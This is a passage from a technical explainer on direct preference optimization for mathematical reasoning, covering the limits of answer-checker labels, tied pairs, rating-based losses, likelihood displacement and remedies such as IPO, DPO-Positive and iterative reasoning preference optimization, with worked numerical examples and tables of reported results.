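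People also find reasoning hard to judge, even when the mathematics is easy. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators the reference solution and asked them to find the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school problems. For one model, 7.9% of right answers had a faulty step if both annotators had to agree on the error, and 31.7% did if one was enough. Current models often produce far longer reasoning traces, so annotators could well disagree more about them.

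A language model can judge at lower cost, but its mistakes enter the labels. Pang and colleagues avoided using one as a judge in 2024, on the grounds that language models were known to be poor at verifying correctness. Models have improved a lot since then, and much of the later work in this section uses them as judges.

Outcome labels take less work to collect than step labels only when a program can check the final answer. Lightman and colleagues point out that, without such an answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake, so labeling the whole solution takes about as much work as finding where it went wrong.

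### Ten solutions to one problem

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem. Four are right and sound, two are right but unsound, and four are wrong. They form 45 possible pairs:

| Pair | Number | Chosen by an answer checker | Chosen by a judge of soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and sound, against wrong | 16 | The sound solution | The sound solution |
| Right but unsound, against wrong | 8 | The unsound solution | Neither (a tie) |
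| Right and sound, against right but unsound | 8 | Neither (a tie) | The sound solution |
| Two solutions of the same type | 13 | Neither (a tie) | Neither (a tie) |

The answer checker gives 24 preferences, one for each pairing of a right solution with a wrong one. Developers normally discard the other 21 pairs as ties. In eight of the 24 preferences, the preferred solution has unsound reasoning. Eight of the discarded pairs contain one solution with sound reasoning and one with unsound reasoning.

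A judge who accepts only sound solutions would also produce 24 preferences, and 16 of them would match the answer checker's. The judge's other eight would rank sound solutions above unsound ones that reach the right answer. The answer checker instead has eight that rank those unsound solutions above solutions with wrong answers.

The best policy keeps the reference model's ratio of sound to unsound solutions among those that reach the right answer. Suppose the ten samples mirror the model's probabilities, so that 40% of its solutions are right and sound, 20% are right but unsound, and 40% are wrong. If training removes nearly all the wrong ones, accuracy rises from 60% to almost 100%. The share of sound solutions rises from 40% to about 67%, but the share that are right but unsound also rises, from 20% to about 33%. This limit comes from the labels, so RLVR with the same answer checker has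 it too.

That calculation considers only one problem. A bad method that happens to work on one problem will often fail on others and appear among their rejected responses, so a model trained on many problems may learn to avoid it. How much this helps depends on how often unsound reasoning gets the right answer, which varies with the model and the problems.

Outcome labels also treat all wrong solutions alike. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, object that a solution with one arithmetic slip gets the same label as one that is flawed from the start. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) used a language model to rate the reasoning of rejected solutions from 1 to 5 in Light-R1, a public set of mathematics pairs for DPO. Few combined sophisticated reasoning with a wrong answer. If that holds elsewhere, the problem with labeling nearly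 correct solutions this way affects only a small part of the data.

### Four hard cases

A proof often has no short final answer to compare with a known one, so a person or a language model has to read it. The resulting label applies to the whole response, but it isn't an outcome label. With one of the prompts in *Reasoning Arena*, a language model gives 1 to a completely correct response, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 otherwise. The prompt requires a valid derivation even if the response also contains a numerical answer. For proofs in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, so a label from a program isn't always an outcome label either.

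With code, the label can be wrong about the outcome. Suppose a model writes a leap-year function that accepts every year divisible by 4. The function will pass tests on 2020, 2023 and 2024, although it is wrong about 1900. The label only means that the function passed these tests. A test on 1900 would catch the error, but more tests wouldn't show whether the reasoning that led to a correct program was sound.

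Suppose a model solves the pencil problem with "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31" and then writes 13 as its answer. An answer checker rejects the response, and DPO treats the two correct steps as part of a bad response. A judge who reads every step but must label the whole response "correct" or "wrong" would also reject it. A more careful judge would not help, because a single label doesn't show where the error is. The remedy is to label each step, or at least to give the response a graded score.

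Multiple-choice questions reward guessing. A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so ten samples yield an average of about 17 pairs of right and wrong answers. The preferred response in each pair is a guess, whatever reasoning accompanies it. With two options, half of all guesses are right. In *Q-Reflector* (2026), a model compares screenshots from before and after an action on a computer interface and gives one of two verdicts. The paper sampled five responses for each of 880 examples and paired right verdicts with wrong ones, which gave 559 pairs. It did not score the explanations separately, and it warns that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Guessing is much less of a problem with open-ended numerical answers, because a random number is rarely right.

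### Keeping ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie, since its two probabilities (that one response wins or the other does) add up to 1. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced it with two older models of comparison that include ties, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson. In the Rao-Kupper version, the probability that the chosen response wins is

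$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(m - \alpha)$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin and α is a threshold below which judges may not notice a difference. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. At a margin of 2, the chosen response then wins with a probability of 0.71, ties with 0.25 and loses with 0.04, whereas the Bradley-Terry model would give it a 0.88 chance of winning. For a pair labelled as a tie, training pushes the margin towards zero.

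They tested this on translation and summarization. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO's training data, with the slightly better response labeled as the winner, made the results worse. The new versions performed about as well with the ties as ordinary DPO did without them, and stayed closer to the reference model. They also learned to recognize ties. With β at 0.1, ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs identified 87% of new clear pairs but 33% of ties, while the Rao-Kupper version identified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties.

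These results may not carry over to ties from an answer checker. In translation, a tie meant that two responses had similar quality, but solutions with the same result can differ greatly in quality. In the ten-solution example, eight of the 21 ties pair a sound solution with an unsound one. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal policy keeps the probability ratio between two tied responses the same as in the reference model. Training on those eight ties would therefore teach the model to preserve the ratio between sound and unsound solutions.

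Breaking the tie by comparing the reasoning is more useful. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that compares generated images and videos and explains its choice. The researchers sampled two explanations per comparison. If only one reached the right verdict, it became the chosen response. If both did, GPT-5.2 picked the one with better reasoning and people checked the choice. If neither did, the researchers discarded the pair. The table shows the model's accuracy with and without the pairs in which both verdicts were right.

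| Training | Images (GenAI-Bench) | Images (MMRB2) | Video (GenAI-Bench) | Video (MJ-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 71.5% | 67.5% | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| DPO, right against wrong only | 72.0% | 68.4% | 80.6% | 70.3% |
| DPO, with right against right added | 73.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 72.0% |

On three of the four tests, the added pairs, which an answer checker would have discarded, improved accuracy more than the ordinary ones had. Part of the gain may come from more training data. Judging images is also very different from mathematics, where *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that DPO on pairs of two right answers helped slightly less than DPO on pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

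### Keeping ratings

A preference shows which response is better but not by how much. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, note that both responses in a pair may be good, or both bad, and that DPO's way of raising one and lowering the other suits only pairs with one good and one bad response. Their method, RDPO, adds the gap $g$ between the two responses' ratings to the loss:

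$$-\log \sigma\left(m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\, g\right)$$

A smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. With β and $\beta_1$ both at 0.1, as in most of the experiments, the gradient weight of a pair with a rating gap of 3 doesn't fall to 0.5 until its margin reaches 3. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Pairs with a large difference in quality therefore move the model further.

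Viano and colleagues tested RDPO with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two general instruction-following benchmarks. It was the best method in three of the six comparisons and second or third in the others. When the researchers swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of the pairs, performance barely changed with moderate trust in the ratings ($\beta_1 = 0.1$) but fell quickly at $\beta_1 = 0.025$.

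RDPO only partly solves the problem that motivated it. It uses only the gap between two ratings, so it treats a pair rated 9 and 8 the same as a pair rated 2 and 1. Viano and colleagues leave the use of individual ratings to future work. RDPO would also gain nothing from an answer checker that scores responses as 1 or 0, because every training pair would have a gap of 1.

Mohsin and colleagues scored the reasoning itself, using a 7-billion-parameter language model to rate each solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. A solution with good reasoning and a small arithmetic error got about 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one about 0.2. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved 79.2% of programming problems when trained with this method, compared with 76.1% when trained with DPO on binary labels. In a separate comparison on mathematics, training on binary labels worked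 slightly better with a quarter of the training data, but training on the scores worked better with half or more.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the scores, because the method also prompts the model to try several solution strategies, repairs weak solutions before pairing them, and trains in two stages. The paper's theoretical argument also overstates the advantage of scores. Mohsin and colleagues claim that ranking $K$ solutions to each of $N$ problems takes at least on the order of $NK^2 \log K$ binary comparisons, against $NK$ scores. But $K$ solutions form only $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 28 for eight solutions, and comparing each pair once gives the full ranking if the comparisons are error-free, as the paper assumes. Scores do contain more information than a ranking if the judge is reliable, and the paper lists its dependence on the judge as a limitation.

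## Why training can make correct solutions less likely

The DPO loss falls as the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses widens, and that gap can widen while both responses become less likely. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has lowered the log-probability of a correct solution by 5 and that of an incorrect one by 15. The implicit rewards are −0.5 and −1.5, so the margin is 1 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313. The correct solution is now about 148 times less likely than under the reference model.

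In the earlier example, where the reference model solves the problem 20% of the time, the best policy with the same β has log-ratios of +1.6 for correct solutions and −8.4 for wrong ones. The gap is again 10, so the loss is again 0.313. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that solves the problem almost every time and for one that has made both solutions less likely.

Probabilities add up to 1, so when both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training even though the loss is also falling. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for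 LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that the danger is greater in mathematics, because only a few of the possible responses are correct.

### How one update can lower both responses

Each DPO update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. Both pushes act on the same network, so each of them also affects the other response. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. After a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

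$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows even if both responses become less likely. The chosen response becomes less likely if $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger. For example, if the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the chosen response changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4, in the same units, so the margin grows by 1.8.

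Mathematics appears to meet both conditions. In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Oh, Choi and colleagues compared the gradients of preferred and rejected responses on MATH, film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data. The updates from the two responses opposed each other much more strongly on MATH, which means that their gradients were more alike. Wrong MATH solutions also had consistently larger gradients than right ones. Oh and colleagues attribute the similarity to the symbols, calculations and intermediate steps that right and wrong solutions to the same problem often share.

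Another explanation is that the loss acts more strongly on the rejected response. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) differentiates the loss with respect to each response's probability ratio (policy over reference model) and finds that the loss is more sensitive to the rejected response's ratio once the chosen response's ratio is larger. With respect to log-probabilities, the two sensitivities are equal in size. Both calculations also show the loss pushing the chosen response's probability up, so the asymmetry may help explain why that probability rises slowly, but it can't explain why it falls. A fall requires the two responses to affect each other through the network.

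### Correct and incorrect solutions that look alike

In the 2024 paper *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues blamed pairs whose responses differ by only a few characters or words. The pencil problem shows how this could happen. Suppose the chosen solution is "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31, so the shop can sell 31" and the rejected one is "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 29, so the shop can sell 29". Everything before the first 31 or 29 is identical, so it has the same probability in both solutions and cancels from the loss. The words "so the shop can sell" come after the difference, so DPO raises their probability when they follow 31 and lowers it when they follow 29. The network represents these two contexts in nearly the same way, so the increase and decrease mostly cancel. If the decrease is stronger, these words become less likely in the correct solution too, even though they have nothing to do with the mistake.

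Razin and colleagues found that displacement can occur without long responses, conflicts between training examples or earlier fine-tuning, though these may make it worse. They trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt at a time. In each prompt, they asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each response was one token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but there the probability shifted to variants such as lowercase "yes". The results were similar without earlier fine-tuning on the preferred tokens.

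The cause in these tests lies in how the model represents words. A language model has a vector for each token, and scores the token by multiplying this vector with its internal state. Training on a pair moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. As a made-up example, let the first number in each vector stand for how negative a word is and the second for how much it has to do with time:

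| Token | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 0) | −2 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 2) | −7 |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | +2 |

Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−1, −2), and the last column is the dot product of this difference with each word's vector. "No" gains 5 relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains the most. "No" and "Never" are both negative words, and "Never" is more negative, so moving away from "Never" also means moving away from "No".

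For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for a fall given above, with internal states in place of gradients. To test it, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, by their score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell more when the pairs had higher scores. Training on pairs with low scores made the chosen responses more likely. Edit distance, the measure of similarity that Pal and colleagues had proposed, did not predict the falls.

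That result suggests that, at least for chat, similarity inside the model matters more than similarity of wording. Chat responses to the same prompt rarely differ by just a few characters, so the test is weak evidence about pairs of mathematical solutions that do. Oh and colleagues' gradient measurements are more relevant to those pairs, and they support the general idea that correct and incorrect solutions are too similar.

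Response length also affects the CHES score. The internal states of current models tend to point in broadly similar directions. If they were all the same unit vector, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would have a score of 100 × 150 − 100², or 5,000. Swapping the two lengths would give −7,500. In the real data, high-scoring pairs also often had a longer rejected response. If a model's wrong solutions tend to be longer than its right ones, an answer checker will produce many of these risky pairs.

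### The KL argument

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that chosen responses should be expected to fall. Their argument starts from an identity for the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

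At the start of training, the KL divergence and the average log-ratio over the reference model's responses are both zero. Once the policy differs from the reference model, the KL divergence is positive, so the average log-ratio must be negative. The average over the chosen responses alone could still be positive. But developers often fine-tune the model on the chosen responses first, as the original DPO paper recommends for data from other models. If the reference model then produces responses like the chosen ones, the average log-ratio of the chosen responses must also fall.

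Without this condition, correct solutions can become more likely. In the example with a 20% success rate and β at 0.5, the implicit rewards under the best policy were 0.59 for correct solutions and −0.41 for wrong ones. Their average, weighted by how often the reference model produces each kind, is −0.21, as the identity requires, but every correct solution is 3.2 times as likely as it was under the reference model.

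Rafailov and colleagues checked the prediction by training Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries. When they first fine-tuned the model on the chosen summaries, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries declined. Without that step, the chosen summaries' implicit rewards stayed above zero. On GSM8K, however, Pang and colleagues found that DPO made correct solutions less likely even when they started from a chat model that they had not fine-tuned on those solutions. The likelihood fell more when they had fine-tuned the model on them first. These results and the one-token experiments suggest that fine-tuning on the chosen responses strengthens displacement but isn't its only cause.

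The KL penalty also fails to prevent a fall in a second way. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual objective, whose penalty covers all possible responses, leads to the same DPO loss as an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If $t$ is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's, each response contributes to the KL penalty in proportion to $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If the penalty covers only two responses, both can fall to 37% of their original probability, which all possible responses can't do at once because their probabilities must sum to 1.

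Pipano and colleagues prove that under the restricted penalty, the best policy makes both responses at most 37% as likely as before, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This condition nearly always holds in mathematics, because a correct solution can almost always be written another way. The proof shows that the DPO loss allows the probability of the correct response to fall sharply, but not that training will lead to this outcome rather than one in which it rises.

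### Labels that never vary

The deterministic preferences of an answer checker leave the DPO loss without a finite best margin, which weakens the hold of β. If a group of labellers instead chose one response 90% of the time, the loss on that pair would be lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. The margin is β times the gap between the log-ratios, so the best gap depends on β:

| How often judges choose the response | Best gap with β = 0.1 | Best gap with β = 1 |
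|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 22 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.6 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

In the last row, β affects how fast the gap grows but no longer limits it. Even human preferences usually fall in that row, because most datasets contain only one judgement per pair.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identified this weakness in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and proposed a loss that avoids it. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they argued that fitting a separate reward model has a restraining effect, which DPO loses by skipping that step.

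This limit is specific to DPO and doesn't apply to every method that uses an answer checker. In RLVR, the same checker gives correct solutions a reward of 1 and wrong ones a reward of 0. With a KL penalty weighted by β = 0.1, the log-ratios of correct and wrong solutions under the best policy differ by exactly 10. DPO uses only the fact that one solution beat the other, which the Bradley-Terry model turns into an infinite difference in reward.

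The chosen response's log-probability can't rise above 0, while the rejected response's has no lower limit. If the gap between them grows toward infinity, most of the growth must therefore eventually come from the rejected response becoming less likely, though this doesn't by itself require the chosen response to become less likely too. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that once the rejected response's probability is close to zero, the loss can be small whatever the chosen response's probability is. Lowering the rejected response's probability further can also lower that of a chosen response that resembles it.

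Razin and colleagues found that displacement doesn't depend on an infinite target, since the probability of chosen responses fell similarly under Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' loss, which aims for a finite gap. The best-supported explanation is therefore that lowering the probability of a rejected response also lowers that of similar chosen responses, and that fine-tuning on chosen responses and using labels that never vary allow larger falls.

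### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

Pang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small change to the loss could make DPO work much better on mathematics. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and built the GSM8K pairs as the previous section describes, 10 per problem from 30 samples. Their loss adds a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen solution:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

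The added term is the supervised fine-tuning loss averaged over the $|y_w|$ tokens of the chosen solution, and α sets its strength. They used α = 1 and β = 0.1.

The added term is weak at first. For a solution of 100 tokens, its push on the chosen solution's log-probability is 1/100, while DPO's push is β times the gradient weight, or 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows, and the two are equal at a margin of about 2.2. Beyond that margin, the added term is stronger, and it keeps raising the correct solution's log-probability after DPO's push has mostly faded.

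After each round of training, the researchers sampled new solutions from the improved model, built new pairs and trained again, using the previous round's model as the reference model. They ran four rounds on GSM8K and three each on MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table shows accuracy with a single response per problem.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
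|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Standard DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Standard DPO after fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the added term, round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | not run | not run |

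On GSM8K, standard DPO and the first round of the new method used the same pairs, so the 11-point difference comes from the loss function. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions before standard DPO did not help, which suggests that the likelihood term is needed during preference training.

Learning from wrong solutions also mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned only on the chosen solutions, the rejected ones also became more likely, almost as likely as the chosen ones. This fits the idea that the two are similar, so raising or lowering the probability of one does the same to the other. On MATH, though, fine-tuning alone accounted for most of the first-round gain, reaching 16.8% compared with 17.7% for the full method.

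Displacement fits the probabilities of the chosen solutions better on GSM8K than on ARC-Challenge and MATH. On GSM8K, these probabilities fell under standard DPO and rose with the added term. On the other two datasets, they barely rose under standard DPO, while accuracy improved by 5 points on ARC-Challenge and fell slightly on MATH. A falling likelihood therefore can't fully explain standard DPO's poor result on MATH, and Pang and colleagues claim only that it may help account for the difference between the methods.

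The gains shrank with every round, and on GSM8K they were 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 percentage points. Pang and colleagues attribute this partly to reusing the same training problems. On ARC-Challenge the number of pairs also fell, from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model no longer got some questions wrong. Doubling the number of pairs in the first GSM8K round raised accuracy only to 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds, so updating the model and sampling again helped more than adding pairs. With 32 responses per problem and a majority vote, accuracy rose from 70.7% for the original model to 88.7% after the fourth round.

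The experiments used one 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 and measured only final answers, so they show that more solutions reached the correct answer, but not that more of them had sound reasoning. Pang and colleagues also note that the previous round's model generated both solutions in each pair, and that the added term may not be necessary for data from other sources.

### What the remedies cost

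DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, penalizes the fall directly. It subtracts an extra amount from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\left( \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l) - \beta\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right) \right)$$

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. If the chosen response has become more likely, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's.

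Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' method, identity preference optimization (IPO), limits the gap instead. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes it, with τ in the role of β, the loss is the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target:

$$\left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

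When τ is 0.1, the target is 5, even if the labels never vary. The next table compares the losses for a chosen solution of 100 tokens, with β and τ set to 0.1 and λ set to 5. For the term that Pang and colleagues added, the table shows the change since the start of training.

| Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | DPO | Change in the added term | DPO-Positive | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 25 |
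| +1.6, −8.4 | 0.313 | −0.016 | 0.313 | 25 |
| −5, −15 | 0.313 | +0.05 | 1.701 | 25 |
| +1.6, −3.4 | 0.474 | −0.016 | 0.474 | 0 |
| −5, −10 | 0.474 | +0.05 | 2.127 | 0 |

Only DPO-Positive heavily penalizes a large fall in the chosen solution's probability. The added term raises the loss by 0.05 in that case, much less than the 0.38 that DPO's loss has dropped, so the term keeps pushing the probability up but doesn't rule out a fall. IPO gives a perfect score in the last row, where the chosen solution is 148 times less likely than at the start. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also criticizes IPO for controlling the ratio between two responses without keeping either close to its original probability. This is consistent with the falls that Razin and colleagues observed under IPO. IPO does stop the gap between the two responses from growing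 without limit, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, cites a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO could avoid it.

IPO's loss, like DPO's, measures change from the reference model, so a policy can meet a fixed target of 5 exactly and still assign a wrong solution a higher probability than the correct one, if the wrong one started out more than $e^5$ times as likely. A smaller τ raises the target but also lets the policy move further from the reference model.

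The added term and DPO-Positive both help keep the chosen solution likely, whether or not its reasoning is sound. Both add a setting that developers must tune. Neither takes much extra computation, because DPO already calculates the probabilities they use.

Filtering the data can prevent this problem without changing the loss. Razin and colleagues trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses sampled from the models themselves. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After ordinary DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the data rewarded only refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding a likelihood term to the loss did.

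Razin and colleagues had to discard most of the dataset, since the filter's benefit disappeared when they kept more than about 15% of the pairs. In mathematics, filtering out similar pairs might also remove the most informative examples, such as a correct solution paired with a copy that differs only by one arithmetic mistake. An answer checker already discards pairs with two right or two wrong answers, which are the counterpart of pairs with two refusals. Razin and colleagues did not test their filter on reasoning.

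Length normalization addresses a different weakness: a log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so small changes in each token's probability can give a long response a large negative value. Suppose every token in both responses has a log-ratio of −0.02, which makes it about 2% less likely. A chosen solution of 100 tokens then has a log-ratio of −2, and a rejected one of 400 tokens has −8. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.437, although training has changed every token's probability by the same factor. Dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response gives −0.02 for both, and the loss stays at 0.693.

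After this division, however, the loss no longer follows from the original objective, in which the reward belongs to the whole response. The division also dilutes the effect of local mistakes. If the log-probability of one wrong number changes by 5 in a 500-token solution, the average changes by only 0.01. Normalization alone doesn't stop displacement either. Oh and colleagues trained with a simple loss on length-normalized probabilities, designed to make correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. Both kinds of solution still became less likely, and accuracy collapsed after about 14,000 training steps.

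### What newer studies found

The added term gave Pang and colleagues a large gain, but it has not reliably done the same for newer models. Oh and colleagues trained three models on solutions to MATH problems, with eight samples per problem and a single round of data. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
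|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 43.6% | 29.6% |
| Standard DPO | 47.9% | 45.6% | 29.7% |
| DPO with the added term | 45.3% | 45.7% | 29.5% |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9% | 47.2% | 25.0% |
| Future Policy Approximation | 51.8% | 49.4% | 30.9% |

Standard DPO did better than both older remedies on the first model, and DPO-Positive left the Llama model worse than before training. The best remedy also varied between benchmarks. With the added term, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 3.6 points higher than with standard DPO on GSM8K, but 4.7 points lower on MATH-500. The experiment makes the 2024 result look less general but doesn't contradict it, because these models are much smaller than Llama-2-70B-Chat and the experiment did not repeat the rounds of sampling.

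Oh and colleagues' method, Future Policy Approximation, weakens the push against wrong solutions before it does damage. It estimates the future policy by extrapolating the change in token scores since training began. If this forecast gives a wrong solution a very low probability, the method reduces the push against that solution before its actual probability falls that far. In tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, weighting only the wrong solutions this way raised average accuracy from 46.3% to 47.9%. Weighting only the right solutions made accuracy collapse to 18.6%, while weighting both raised it to 51.8%. Halving the push against wrong solutions did not help, so its timing seems to matter more than its overall size.

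Pipano and colleagues change the KL penalty so that it no longer favours lowering the probability of both responses. Their loss, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference model's. If the chosen response falls to half its original probability, its β doubles, which makes the penalty twice as strong. They report competitive benchmark results and less displacement than with DPO, but they trained on Reddit summaries, so the effect on mathematics is unknown.

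Eliminating the downward push would probably be a mistake. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues measured whether each part of the DPO loss, at earlier points in training, moved the model towards the responses it gave at the end. On prompts from a different dataset than the training data, the push against rejected responses initially moved the model away from those final responses but later moved it towards them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the push may help DPO generalize. This evidence comes from chat data, and a model's final responses aren't necessarily good. Still, versions of the training methods that adjusted the push over time did better than the originals, including on reasoning.

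### When a falling likelihood is harmless

A model can solve more problems while the particular solutions in its training data become less likely. Its accuracy is the total probability of all correct solutions, and any one long solution is a tiny part of that total. If a correct solution becomes 148 times less likely while other correct solutions gain more probability than it loses, accuracy improves. In Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, the chosen solutions became less likely under standard DPO, but accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.8%. The added term led to a much larger gain.

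Some of the fall in probability may also undo earlier fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on the chosen solutions gives extra probability to their exact wording. Losing that extra probability does no harm if the model can still express the same solutions in other ways. Razin and colleagues likewise infer from DPO's success at general instruction following that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

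A drop in the probability of correct solutions is harmful when that probability moves to wrong answers or broken text. This is more likely for short responses, because a one-word answer has few good alternatives. A long proof or calculation has many good alternatives, but also many more ways to go wrong. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts which responses will gain probability, but in general it can't yet predict whether they will be good or bad.

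Training can also fail even when the chosen responses become more likely. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization (2025)*, DPO raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of another non-preferred response that had been likely before training. For problems with known answers, developers can check whether training is working by sampling new solutions along the way and measuring how many are correct. This check can reveal a drop in correct answers, but it can't detect a shift from sound solutions to unsound ones that still reach the correct answer.

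## Whether response-level labels can reveal which step went wrong

A wrong solution usually contains correct steps as well as mistakes. A teacher could point to the mistake, but a preference pair shows only that one whole solution is better than another. Training on many solutions might still reveal the faulty step, depending on how a single label affects the individual tokens and how many solutions contain that step.

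### How one label affects each token

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient for a pair contains a difference of two sums:

$$\sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,j} \mid x, y_{w,<j}) \;-\; \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,j} \mid x, y_{l,<j})$$

DPO multiplies this difference by β and by the pair's weight. At the start of training, with β at 0.1, every token therefore gets a push of 0.05, upward in the chosen response and downward in the rejected one, whether it belongs to a mistake or to a correct step.

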